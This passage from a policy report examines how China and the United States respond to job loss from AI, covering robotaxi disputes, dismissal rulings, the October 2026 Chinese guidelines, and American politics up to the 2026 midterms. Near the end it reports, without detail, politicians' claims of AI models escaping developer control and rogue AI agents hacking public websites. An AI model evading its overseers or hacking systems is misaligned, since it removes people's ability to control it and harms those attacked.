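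In practice, much of the help went to employers. After the central government issued employment guidelines in December 2018, about a third of the provinces published their own measures. Most of these cut taxes and electricity prices or raised export tax refunds, according to Yicai Global's *Workers Must Approve Layoffs, China's Shandong Province Says*. Struggling firms in Shandong could also postpone social insurance payments.

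The government paid workers directly when it decided to shrink the coal industry. Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* reports that it committed 100 billion yuan between 2016 and 2020 to an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers. That is about 77,000 yuan ($11,000) per worker, and local governments were supposed to add similar sums. In Wuhai, a city in Inner Mongolia, officials used the money for early retirement, severance and overdue wages, and attracted chemical plants to provide new jobs. Nobody there reported any petitions, the usual way to complain to the authorities. Local governments now have much less money for this kind of support.

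Youth unemployment has been the main worry since the pandemic. In mid-2023 the unemployment rate among those aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3 percent, nearly double its 2019 level. The statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure, which suggested how sensitive the subject had become. It resumed several months later with a measure that leaves out students, and by August 2025 that measure had reached a record 18.9 percent. Because the two measures differ, we cannot tell from these figures whether young people's prospects improved in between.

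Many local governments told state firms to hire more graduates, and some required that graduates make up at least half of new recruits. The effect may not last. Stephen G. cites economists who found that employment rose when firms received subsidies but the gains reversed a year later. These problems predate the measures on AI and jobs that the government has taken since 2024.

### Protecting jobs in China at the expense of jobs abroad

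A government can protect employment by supporting the people who might lose their jobs or the firms that employ them. China has relied heavily on supporting firms. Sheehan notes that President Xi Jinping has warned against "welfarism", which Xi thinks makes people idle. If firms keep producing but Chinese households do not buy the extra goods, the firms have to sell them abroad.

| Measure | Effect on Chinese jobs | Likely effect on workers abroad |
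|---|---|---|
| Public works | Creates construction jobs | Good, because China imports more |
| Higher export refunds | Protect jobs in export factories | Bad for workers at competing firms |
| Cheaper power and lower taxes for firms | Keep weak firms in business | Bad if the firms export their extra output |
| Limits on layoffs | Delay job losses | Small, unless firms cut prices to keep staff busy |
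| Income support for households | Creates jobs through spending | Good, because households buy some imports |

The evidence is strongest for export refunds, which clearly increased Chinese exports. The evidence that they caused job losses abroad is less direct, because studies of Chinese imports and American jobs do not show how many jobs any one Chinese policy eliminated. Some of the workers who lost their jobs were probably in other exporting countries, as with clothing in 2005.

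Chinese officials generally reject the accusation that state support floods foreign markets, and say their firms sell abroad because they are competitive. Gourdon and colleagues offer a more specific defence of the refunds, arguing that an incomplete refund is in effect a tax on exports. Between 2002 and 2012, only 16 percent of product categories had a complete refund. If China had refunded the tax in full, as many Western countries do, its exports might have been 45 percent higher.

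This answers the charge that the refunds were an unfair subsidy, but not the complaint of a foreign worker who lost a job after they rose. An increase in the refund can displace workers even if the new level is fair. A Mexican factory competing with Chinese firms in 2008 had already adapted to the old refund, and the higher one made its rivals' goods cheaper during a recession.

China could also reply that its own factory workers were losing jobs. Industrial employment was nearly a million lower at the end of 2004 than in 1998, according to *China's Labor Economy*. This is evidence against a simple transfer of jobs from one country to another, but it does not rule out displacement. Chinese factories were producing much more with fewer people, and their low prices could still close factories elsewhere.

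These side effects matter for international agreements because they move the fear of job loss from one country to another. When Beijing prevents layoffs in Guangdong by helping exporters, workers in other countries have more reason to oppose open trade with China, which shrinks their governments' win-sets. China would find it hard to accept strict limits on such support, which it has used in every recent slump. It could accept them more easily if it protected household incomes instead of production. The health spending of 2009 was a step in that direction, but Xi's objections to welfare make a larger one less likely.

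## China's response to job loss from AI

For years the Chinese government feared unemployment but did not worry that AI would cause it. That began to change in 2024, after taxi drivers in Wuhan objected to driverless cars. By October 2026 the government had issued national guidelines on AI and employment, but it was still urging firms to adopt AI quickly.

### The Wuhan robotaxis

In 2024 the technology company Baidu was expanding Apollo Go, its driverless taxi service, in Wuhan. In late June a local taxi company published a letter about falling incomes. Most of it concerned ride-hailing apps, but readers seized on a passage accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" (livelihoods) of drivers. About two weeks later a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian. The pedestrian wasn't seriously injured, but the argument over drivers' jobs became a top topic on Chinese social media.

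Several influential people in Chinese AI policy separately told Sheehan that this dispute made officials take job loss from AI seriously. He finds the officials' reaction out of proportion to what happened. One contact told him that drivers had also paralysed the service by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute. Sheehan could find no record of this, but such a protest would help explain their alarm, because the Communist Party watches closely for collective action.

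For several months in late 2024, Chinese authorities stopped approving new Apollo Go vehicles and the service's expansion to other cities, according to *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026).

### How widespread is the worry?

Sheehan's survey is the best-known sign that Chinese policy experts have become more worried about job loss from AI. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, he asked roughly a dozen people who advise the government and companies on AI to rank seven risks over the next decade by how much each worried them. Job loss ranked sixth in 2024 and second in 2026, when it was almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five.

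He calls these surveys very unscientific. The groups were small, he did not choose them at random, and participants may not have said what they really thought. If different people took part the second time, that could explain some of the change.

Larger surveys suggest the public is worried too. In a 2025 *People's Daily* survey, about 72 percent of young respondents were concerned about finding good jobs and about AI's effects, which the survey combined into one item. The research arm of the technology company Tencent surveyed more than 3,000 internet users that September, and nearly 80 percent feared AI would devalue their skills. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, which cites both surveys, estimates that 72 percent of Chinese workers do jobs that require physical presence, compared with 47 percent of Americans. If so, software that does office work threatens a smaller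 share of jobs in China than in the United States.

Some of those office jobs are already harder to find. In the first quarter of 2026, hiring demand was 29 percent lower than a year earlier for editors, 23 percent lower for customer service staff and 21 percent lower for visual designers, according to recruitment data reported by Global Neighbours. AI is only part of the reason, because many companies were also short of revenue in a slow economy.

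This worry has not made most people hostile to AI. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) quotes an analyst who sees far less anti-AI feeling in China than elsewhere. Many workers respond by learning to use AI before their colleagues do, which makes them competitors rather than allies.

### From risk assessments to a promised policy

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its "AI+" plan to spread AI through almost every industry. One passage called for assessing the risks AI applications pose to employment and steering innovation towards areas that could create more jobs. The plan also proposed adjusting the level of automation in manufacturing to keep employment stable, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*.

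Sheehan expected the risk assessments to come to nothing, but within months a standards group finalized guidance on how to carry them out for generative AI. The guidance is general and voluntary, but Chinese regulators often start this way and tighten the rules later. For example, a requirement to label AI-generated content first appeared in a 2021 regulation, with little enforcement, and became precise only in autumn 2025.

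Official language also became blunter. In 2024 the first version of China's AI Safety and Governance Framework mentioned only a change in "traditional views on employment". The second version, in September 2025, warned that AI was lowering the value of labour and would significantly reduce demand for traditional work.

In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and employment. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 called for a comprehensive response to the effects of AI and other new technologies on jobs. A separate employment plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), followed in June. It makes avoiding large-scale unemployment the minimum goal and links jobs to the country's long-term stability.

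According to Semafor, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese vice premier was "shaken" in 2025 when the country's largest employers described what AI might do to their workforces.

### Can a firm dismiss a worker because of AI?

Chinese employers need a legal reason to dismiss someone. One accepted reason is a major change in the "objective circumstances" on which the contract was based, and some companies have argued that AI is such a change.

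In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicized an arbitration case that rejected this argument. A company had used AI to replace a worker who collected map data. The arbitrators ruled that a major change had to be unforeseeable and outside the company's control, like a natural disaster or a new government policy. The company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not pass the risk on to its employee. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan ($113,956), Stephen G. reports. The arbitration authority added that employers should first consider changing the contract, retraining the worker or offering a transfer.

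A court in Hangzhou reached a similar decision, which it publicized on 28 April 2026. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that a man named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan ($3,640) a month checking the output of AI models. When AI took over this work, his company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan in compensation. The court ruled that AI was not a major change of the kind the law requires and that a job with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

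These rulings make replacing people more expensive but do not prevent it. ChinaTalk puts Zhou's award at more than 260,000 yuan, or about ten months of his old salary. If this came on top of the company's earlier offer, the total was about 23 months' pay. A company that expects software to do a job for many years might be willing to spend that much.

Employers can also avoid such cases by using short-term contracts, hiring through agencies or leaving posts empty when people quit. A struggling firm that does end up in court might win, since the Hangzhou court pointed out that the company had not been downsizing or in operational difficulty, according to Fortune (2026). Workers may not complain either, because some fear that an arbitration record will deter future employers. A friend of Sheehan's told him, more hopefully, that such claims are common and workers often win.

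The Beijing and Hangzhou rulings matter mainly because they show employers what the government currently wants. ChinaTalk explains that Chinese courts are not independent, and that a case becomes nationally important when senior officials want to publicize it. Officials could therefore stop promoting these cases if their priorities changed. Scanlon, by contrast, compares the Beijing case to a legal precedent in the United States. In June 2026 the government was still preparing a comprehensive AI law, according to *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls* (Zhang, 2026).

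### The guidelines of October 2026

On 23 October 2026 the State Council's General Office published the promised policy, addressed to provincial governments and central ministries. The full text, in 凤凰网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), sets out 18 tasks in six areas.

| Area | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Creating jobs with AI | 4 | Special loans for AI firms, cheaper AI tools for small businesses, new occupations |
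| Employment-friendly adoption | 3 | Caution in labour-intensive industries, notice to workers, risk assessments |
| Skills | 2 | University courses, training for graduates, migrants and the unemployed |
| Employment services | 3 | AI tools for job matching, help for displaced workers |
| Labour rights and social security | 3 | Action against discrimination by algorithms, wider pension coverage |
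| Monitoring and response | 3 | Shared data, surveys, plans for handling job losses |

Most of the 18 tasks promote AI or help workers adapt to it. The first is to carry out the "AI+" plan in depth. Only two directly concern how companies replace workers.

One of these tells officials to promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In labour-intensive industries, it tells them to manage the scope, intensity and pace of AI use cautiously, to limit harm to workers. The text does not list these industries or define an acceptable pace. A clothing factory is clearly labour-intensive, but local officials would have to decide whether a call centre is.

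The same task encourages companies to experiment with a "buffer period", in which a company introducing AI on a large scale would tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. The text sets no length for this period, though Liu Qingfeng, head of the AI company iFlytek, had proposed 6 to 12 months before layoffs. A senior official of the state-run trade union federation had pointed to foreign practices that China could adopt, such as limiting how many workers a firm may replace in one type of job to 30 percent, or charging firms an extra tax of 0.5 to 3 percent to fund unemployment benefits. The guidelines include neither measure.

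The other task is to assess employment risk. If an AI project needs government permission to enter a market and could cause heavy job losses, the review has to include this assessment. A new robotaxi service would probably need one. For other projects, officials decide whether an assessment makes sense. The text doesn't require reviewers to reject a project that would displace many workers, but the relevant departments have to arrange support for those workers.

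The monitoring tasks may help the government see more clearly how AI is affecting employment. Ministries are to share data on AI and employment, build early-warning models for regions and industries, and survey which jobs AI creates and eliminates. The existing system for preventing mass unemployment will also cover job losses from AI, so officials must plan how to respond to them. They must also coordinate how they handle labour disputes related to AI.

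### What is binding, and on whom

The guidelines are instructions to officials and create few new duties for companies. They contain no penalties, deadlines or budget. Labour and economic planning departments at each level of government coordinate the work, and local governments adapt it to their own conditions (Global Times, *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks*, 2026).

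| Protection | Does it bind companies? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing limits on dismissal | Yes | Arbitrators and courts, if a worker complains |
| Risk assessment for projects that need permission | Indirectly | The authority reviewing the project |
| Caution in labour-intensive industries | No | Local officials, through pressure or permits |
| Advance notice and buffer period | No | Nobody, unless a later rule requires them |

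Local officials may still act on vague instructions. They can lose their posts over strikes, so they have reason to be careful where displaced workers could organize. But they also want fast growth and need companies to invest. Stephen G. cites the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who argues that this conflict has long weakened enforcement of Chinese labour law. An official who expects no protest may let a company automate.

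Workers have little power to press for stricter enforcement. The official union federation has about 300 million members on paper, but it is not allowed to lead strikes and must support the party's policy of adopting AI.

### Why the government prefers jobs to welfare

The government could instead let companies replace workers with AI, then pay those workers a decent income itself. But President Xi Jinping already opposed "welfarism" before the current alarm about job loss. In a 2021 speech, he criticized Latin American countries for supporting people who did not work. He objects partly because he fears that governments will promise more than they can afford. Sheehan suspects that the objection is also ideological, and that Xi is unlikely to change his mind easily.

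Local governments are also short of money, although they have to fund most public services. Stephen G. describes how a promise to pay local civil servants at least six months' wages a year shrank to three months. Employers pay for much of social insurance, typically contributing 16 percent of a worker's pay for pensions alone. Raising these contributions to help displaced workers would make employing people more expensive and using AI more attractive.

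Not everyone in China accepts this position. Cai Fang, one of the country's leading labour economists, expects AI eventually to replace all human jobs. He wants higher social spending and has suggested exploring a universal basic income. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he also calls for changes to the household registration system.

The October guidelines take only small steps in this direction. They promise full and timely unemployment insurance to those already entitled to it, encourage more workers in flexible jobs to join the main pension scheme, and expand a trial of injury insurance. Much of the official response is training. A *People's Daily* commentary in March 2026 even described lifelong learning as part of a safety net for workers.

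Without a larger welfare system, supporting displaced workers falls to their employers. A profitable technology company may be able to do this, but a failing one cannot keep people it does not need. The re-employment centres of the 1990s had the same weakness.

### Slowing AI, calming the public or buying time?

China combines these protections with very ambitious targets for AI use. The Chinese text of the "AI+" plan, by 国务院 (2025), aims for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a usage rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. A company could contribute to these targets without dismissing anyone, for example by giving its accountants an AI assistant. But once the assistant does half of their work, the company has a reason to employ fewer accountants.

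AI adoption is already rising quickly. The share of industrial companies that reported using AI models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025, according to the research firm IDC, whose figures Chan and Fu cite. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives a lower official figure of more than 30 percent for manufacturers above a certain size. *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives another official figure of over 80 percent for "key industries". These figures clearly measure different things, but none is evidence of a general slowdown.

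Scanlon nevertheless argues that concern for jobs is limiting the spread of AI. Her strongest evidence is the pause in robotaxi approvals. An industry representative also told her that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect couriers. The Meituan claim is one person's account, and the robotaxi pause lasted only months. But both examples involve large groups of workers who do the same job, gather in the same places and could protest together. Editors and designers are more scattered, and officials do not seem to have stepped in when companies hired fewer of them.

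Another interpretation is that the government is mainly trying to calm people while AI spreads at full speed. In March 2026 an analyst quoted in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* said adoption seemed a higher priority than preventing job losses. State media have urged technology companies not to exaggerate what AI can do, and online platforms not to tell people they will be left behind. Officials emphasize new occupations and stable employment. Xinhua once compared opponents of driverless cars to the sock knitters who smashed machines, but official media now treat fear of job loss as a legitimate problem.

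Managing opinion is part of the policy, but it doesn't explain the rulings. A government that only wanted to reassure people would have little reason to publicize cases that cost companies money and show other workers how to make claims, and less need for early-warning systems.

Sheehan thinks the authorities see the limits on dismissal as a way to slow the transition and gain time. This explanation fits the evidence best. Each measure makes it a little harder to replace people, and regulators can strengthen the measures later. Time is also more useful to China than to many countries, because its workforce is shrinking. If 5 percent of a 100-person department leaves or retires each year and the company replaces no one, 77 people remain after five years without any dismissals.

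But this protects people who have jobs while making it harder for others to find one. The young people who would have filled the 23 posts are not hired. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who were not students was already 16.9 percent in March 2026, according to Scanlon. Buying time could worsen the kind of unemployment that has worried the government most since the pandemic.

The next few years should show how serious the government is. Scanlon's interpretation will look stronger if the government makes the buffer period compulsory, or if reviewers reject profitable projects because of their effect on jobs. If the assessments become a formality while hiring keeps falling, the protections will look more like an attempt to reassure people.

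### Does Beijing need foreign commitments?

Much of the unrest that Chinese leaders fear would come from decisions made in China, by companies they can regulate. They did not need a promise from the United States before pausing robotaxis in Wuhan, because no foreign competitor gained customers there when Apollo Go stopped expanding. In the two-country game, this means the market share at stake, *s*, is close to zero, so the government would restrain robotaxis on its own once the cost of unrest exceeded 4 instead of 7.

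Protecting jobs is riskier in export industries, because a factory that keeps unnecessary workers may lose orders to a foreign rival that doesn't. Sheehan suggests that this risk is smaller than it was 25 years ago. China now dominates many supply chains, so its manufacturers may be able to keep some extra staff without losing customers. If he is right, the Chinese government can protect jobs even in some export industries without asking other countries to do the same.

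Competition matters more to the AI industry itself. When the founder of the robot maker Unitree supported a tax on what robots produce, a former vice president of the online retailer JD.com objected that China's priority should be leading in technology. Other countries might answer that objection by committing to the same tax. But the goal of leading in technology also gives Beijing a reason to reject limits on developing AI, even if it accepts limits on using AI in particular jobs.

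Domestic control cannot protect Chinese workers from AI used abroad. Wu Hong, an adviser to a Chinese media research institute, told Stephen G. that Western countries could use AI and robots to bring manufacturing home. A Chinese court can award compensation to a worker whose employer buys robots, but it cannot stop an automated factory in Ohio from taking that employer's customers. Beijing would have reason to want limits on such factories, but the United States would have little reason to accept them. China is more likely to seek an opening agreement that gives its exports access to foreign markets.

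The October guidelines do not mention foreign commitments on jobs, although some Chinese commentators have proposed talks on the subject. The omission suggests that officials still treat displacement mainly as a domestic problem. They might change their minds if companies that kept their workers began losing business to foreign firms that had not. Beijing would then have to relax its protections or persuade other countries to adopt similar ones.

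China could easily promise to introduce AI cautiously in labour-intensive industries, since it has already told its officials to do so. But a foreign government would want to know which industries, how cautiously and how it could check, and China's guidelines don't specify any of this. If China agreed to such details, it would lose the freedom to speed up or slow down adoption as conditions change. Governments in the 1920s kept similar freedom by passing eight-hour laws without ratifying the international convention on working hours, and for now China has the same reason to prefer its own rules to a treaty.

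## The American politics of AI job loss

The American government has done less than China's to limit how companies replace workers with AI. Politicians who worry about lost jobs disagree about the remedy. Some want the United States to develop AI faster than China, others want to keep out foreign products and labour, and others want to slow its development. Calls for a slowdown multiplied in autumn 2026, mainly because people who build AI warned that it could kill everyone.

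### Lost jobs and public worry

*AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reported in June 2026 that AI had eliminated more than 115,000 jobs since January. American employers normally lay off or dismiss over 1.5 million people a month, so AI would account for less than 2 percent of layoffs and dismissals over that period even if all those jobs were American. The count is also rough, because it is hard to tell whether AI caused a layoff.

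Many more people have heard about AI layoffs than have lost a job to AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of young adults in an August survey said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Because that figure includes people who only know someone affected, one laid-off designer with 20 friends can add 21 people to it.

A Gallup poll found in September that the share of U.S. workers who fear technology could make their job obsolete had risen from 20 to 27 percent in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). Worry about AI and jobs in general is more common. In a June poll, most Americans feared job losses from AI (The American Bazaar, *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows*, 2026). Some of them presumably feel safe themselves but expect AI to displace other people.

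In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. It was still 52 percent in June 2026 (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*), although worry about job loss was rising. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compared five surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

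People can dislike AI's effect on jobs and still expect it to make the country richer. Berkowitz reports an October survey of more than 7,300 adults. Those who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points, but those who doubted it would create more jobs outnumbered those who expected it to by about 30 points. A politician who promises growth from AI is therefore telling many voters something they already believe, without addressing their worry about jobs.

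### The midterm elections of November 2026

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. AI played a part, but prices and the economy mattered to far more people. In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 85 percent of adults named the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 69 percent named health care and 35 percent named AI (EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026)). Asked to choose a single issue, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)).

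These figures may understate fear of job loss from AI, because a bookkeeper who expects software to take her job might reasonably name the economy as her main concern.

Voters reacted most visibly to data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. Large majorities opposed building one in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed local data centres. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) concludes that anger over data centres helped the Democrats, while well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to win races.

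This anger was more about the electricity bills, water use and noise that people living near data centres complain about than about jobs. Garekar reports that utility bills have risen by as much as 267 percent over five years in some areas. Fortune (2025) described a similar backlash in the November 2025 elections in Virginia and New Jersey, driven mainly by the cost of electricity and partly by fear of job loss. Concern about AI's environmental effects also grew in the year before the midterms (PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026)).

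In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted and won among voters who opposed local data centres, according to CBS News (2026). Husted had co-sponsored the PREPARE bill to study aid for workers displaced by AI. Brown also led by a wide margin among people unhappy with the economy, so Husted's defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of the bill.

The Democrats' victory also did not clearly show what voters wanted them to do about AI. In an Ipsos poll (2026) three weeks before the election, 26 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 19 percent trusted the Republicans more. Forty-nine percent trusted neither party, the highest share for any of the 13 issues in the poll.

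### Racing to keep the industry

President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are the most prominent supporters of racing China on AI. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

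Supporters of racing often add that a pause is impossible because China would not join it. Trump made a version of this argument on social media in September, when he wrote that President Xi had announced China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". In the same post, he called warnings that AI could destroy humanity a hoax (linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

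Trump argues that investment in AI will bring jobs. In the same post, he called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history and complained that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. He has said that the jobs from a data centre are "enormous". PBS News reported that data centres create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's advocates claim. Most of the work is in construction and ends when the building opens. Finland is an American ally, so an agreement with China would not stop that kind of competition for investment.

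Even if racing creates jobs in the AI industry, it may destroy more jobs elsewhere. Suppose fast AI development creates 50,000 jobs at AI companies and data centres but displaces 200,000 office workers, a net loss of 150,000 jobs. Slowing down would be worse for employment only if foreign rivals with better AI then took enough customers from American companies to eliminate more than 150,000 jobs. That could happen in software or finance, which sell to the whole world. It is less likely in hospitals, schools and local government, because American patients will not switch to a Chinese hospital that has better software.

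Job loss is probably a secondary argument for Bessent. Someone who believes that nothing else would matter if China led in AI is thinking about power as well as employment, and would want to race even if every forecast showed higher unemployment. In the two-country game, this person thinks a country loses a great deal by holding back alone, and evidence about layoffs will not change that estimate much.

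The claim that China would not pause is stronger for AI development than for AI use. The Chinese government wants to lead in the technology, but it has paused the expansion of robotaxis once and told officials to introduce AI cautiously in labour-intensive industries. Even if China refused to stop training new models, it could still agree on how fast to automate particular jobs. It is also hard to know what China would accept in exchange for American restraint unless the United States offers some.

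Supporters of racing do not reject every agreement. Bessent criticized "alarmism" about AI in October but favored safe development and more cooperation with China, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). In November he said in New York that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The administration's position therefore leaves room for an agreement on safety but very little for one on restraint.

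### Keeping out Chinese products and foreign labour

Other politicians want to protect American workers or companies from foreign competition. Supporters officially cited jobs to justify some of the measures in this table and security to justify others.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff on Chinese electric cars, 2024 | Raised the rate from 25 to 100 percent | Jobs and unfair competition |
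| Connected-vehicle rule, January 2025 | Bans cars with certain Chinese software from model year 2027, and hardware from 2030 | Security |
| No Adversarial AI Act, a bill of June 2025 | Would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies | Security |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill of July 2025 | Would cut off federal grants and loans to companies that move call centres abroad | Jobs |
| Investigation of imported robots and machinery, September 2025 | Could lead to tariffs | Security |
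| HIRE Act, a bill of September 2025 | Would tax payments for outsourced services at 25 percent | Jobs |

The measures against Chinese software are meant to protect security, because officials fear that China could collect data or interfere with cars and computers. The two bills against outsourcing are meant to protect jobs, and they apply to every foreign country. Both concerns have shaped policy on cars, since the tariff was meant to protect workers and the later rule to prevent spying and sabotage.

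The official reason for a tariff can be misleading. The American law behind the robot investigation allows tariffs only to protect national security, but it also requires officials to consider unemployment caused by imports. A government that mainly wants to save factory jobs therefore has a reason to call its tariff a security measure.

The goals of creating jobs and protecting security can also conflict. In January 2026 Trump said in Detroit that he would welcome Chinese carmakers that built factories in the United States and hired Americans. A Chinese factory in Michigan could employ thousands of people, but its cars might still contain the software that the connected-vehicle rule was meant to exclude.

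Restricting Chinese AI would do little for people who lose their jobs to American AI. Suppose processing an invoice costs a company $2 with a clerk, 10 cents with an American model and 2 cents with a Chinese one. If the Chinese model is banned, the company will switch to the American one and pay 8 cents more per invoice, which doesn't help the clerk. Similarly, a tariff on Chinese cars may protect people who make cars in Ohio, but not taxi drivers in Phoenix who compete with American robotaxis.

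A tariff on robots is different, because it makes automation itself more expensive. If a robot costs $120,000 and saves a factory $40,000 a year, it pays for itself in three years. A 25 percent tariff would raise the price to $150,000 and the payback time to three years and nine months. A company that wanted its money back within three and a half years would keep its workers for longer. But factories abroad could still buy the robot for $120,000 and undercut the American factory, so the US might also need a tariff on imports of whatever the factory makes.

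A tax on outsourcing could even speed up automation. If an hour of customer service cost $10 from a call centre abroad, $11 from an AI system and $20 from a call centre in Ohio, a company would choose the foreign call centre. A 25 percent tax would raise the foreign price to $12.50, and the company would switch to AI. The tax would bring the work home only if AI could not do it well. The call-centre bill partly addresses this problem by letting customers ask for a human agent in the United States.

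Voters seem to want American workers to at least share in the AI boom. Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), a December 2025 survey published by a manufacturing lobby, found that 73 percent of respondents wanted data-centre projects to use American-made materials to create as many jobs as possible. This kind of protectionism is compatible with racing, since it would place demands on the companies that build data centres without limiting how many they build.

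### Slowing AI down to save jobs

Unions are the clearest supporters of limiting AI to protect jobs. The AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, wants guarantees that employers will not use AI to lay people off or cut their pay. It also wants to ban automated decisions on hiring, firing and discipline. National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, insists that hospitals should have to get union approval for any technology that affects patient care.

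These demands concern how employers use AI. A hospital that signed such a contract would have to negotiate before introducing an AI system, but the system's developer could continue to improve it. The demands are also limited to places where unions have power. Garekar points out that unions represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce at risk.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has warned that AI could cause both job losses and catastrophe. In October 2025 he published a Senate staff report estimating that AI and automation could replace almost 100 million American jobs within ten years. In June 2026 he proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies to create a public wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has also warned about automation, called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. These taxes would share the money from AI more widely and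 might slow AI somewhat by making it less profitable, but they would not stop a company from replacing its clerks with AI.

When Sanders called for an immediate pause in early September 2026, he gave a different reason. He cited recent cases of AI models escaping their developers' control, and argued that it was irresponsible to let companies make the models more advanced.

### What fear of catastrophe changed

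On 8 September, within days of that call, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI follow human intentions, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, soon called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

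The same warnings revived older bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote a letter demanding a vote on their proposal for a federal programme to test and monitor AI systems. The letter cited groups of rogue AI agents that had hacked public websites. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system.

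In November 2025 Hawley also introduced a bill with Senator Mark Warner to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. He treated the two dangers differently, proposing data collection for job loss and federal testing of the technology for loss of control.

The timing also suggests that fear of catastrophe, rather than fear of job loss, caused the push for a pause. Worry about jobs had been rising gradually for at least a year, and the main proposals for dealing with it were retraining, better unemployment insurance and taxes to pay for them. Demands to stop or control advanced AI, by contrast, came within days of specific incidents and warnings.

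Fear of job loss may still have made Americans more receptive when politicians asked for a pause in September. In February 2026, long before the warnings, nearly two-thirds of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. It is hard to say how much of this distrust came from fear of job loss, because people also worry about privacy, false information and their children.

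By late September, 86 percent of adults in a Quinnipiac University poll supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed its development, EconoTimes reports. In another September poll, 53 percent of Democrats but 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)).

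Congress did not pass a pause or the testing bill before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said Congress should not smother American innovation and scheduled only a narrow bill on data centres. After the election, Sanders declared AI a national emergency and repeated the call for a pause.

### Domestic limits or an international agreement?

People who want to slow AI for different reasons need different things from other countries.

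| Demand | Main stated reason | Would it work without China? |
|---|---|---|
| Block a local data centre | Electricity, water and noise | Yes |
| Ban layoffs caused by AI | Jobs | Yes, where companies have few foreign competitors |
| Test advanced models | Loss of control and attacks by AI agents | Partly, because foreign models could still cause harm |
| Pause advanced AI | Catastrophe | Only while Chinese developers remain behind |

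Opponents of data centres have the least reason to want a treaty. A family in Pennsylvania that objects to higher electricity bills will be satisfied if the company builds in Texas or Finland. State officials have responded with local rules. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, for instance, ordered developers who need state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs, the environment and worker training.

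Such rules do little to protect jobs from AI, because an office in Philadelphia can use a data centre anywhere. Widespread opposition could make computing scarcer and more expensive, but the price would have to rise enormously to protect many jobs. In the invoice example, even if the cost of the American model doubled to 20 cents, the clerk would still cost ten times as much.

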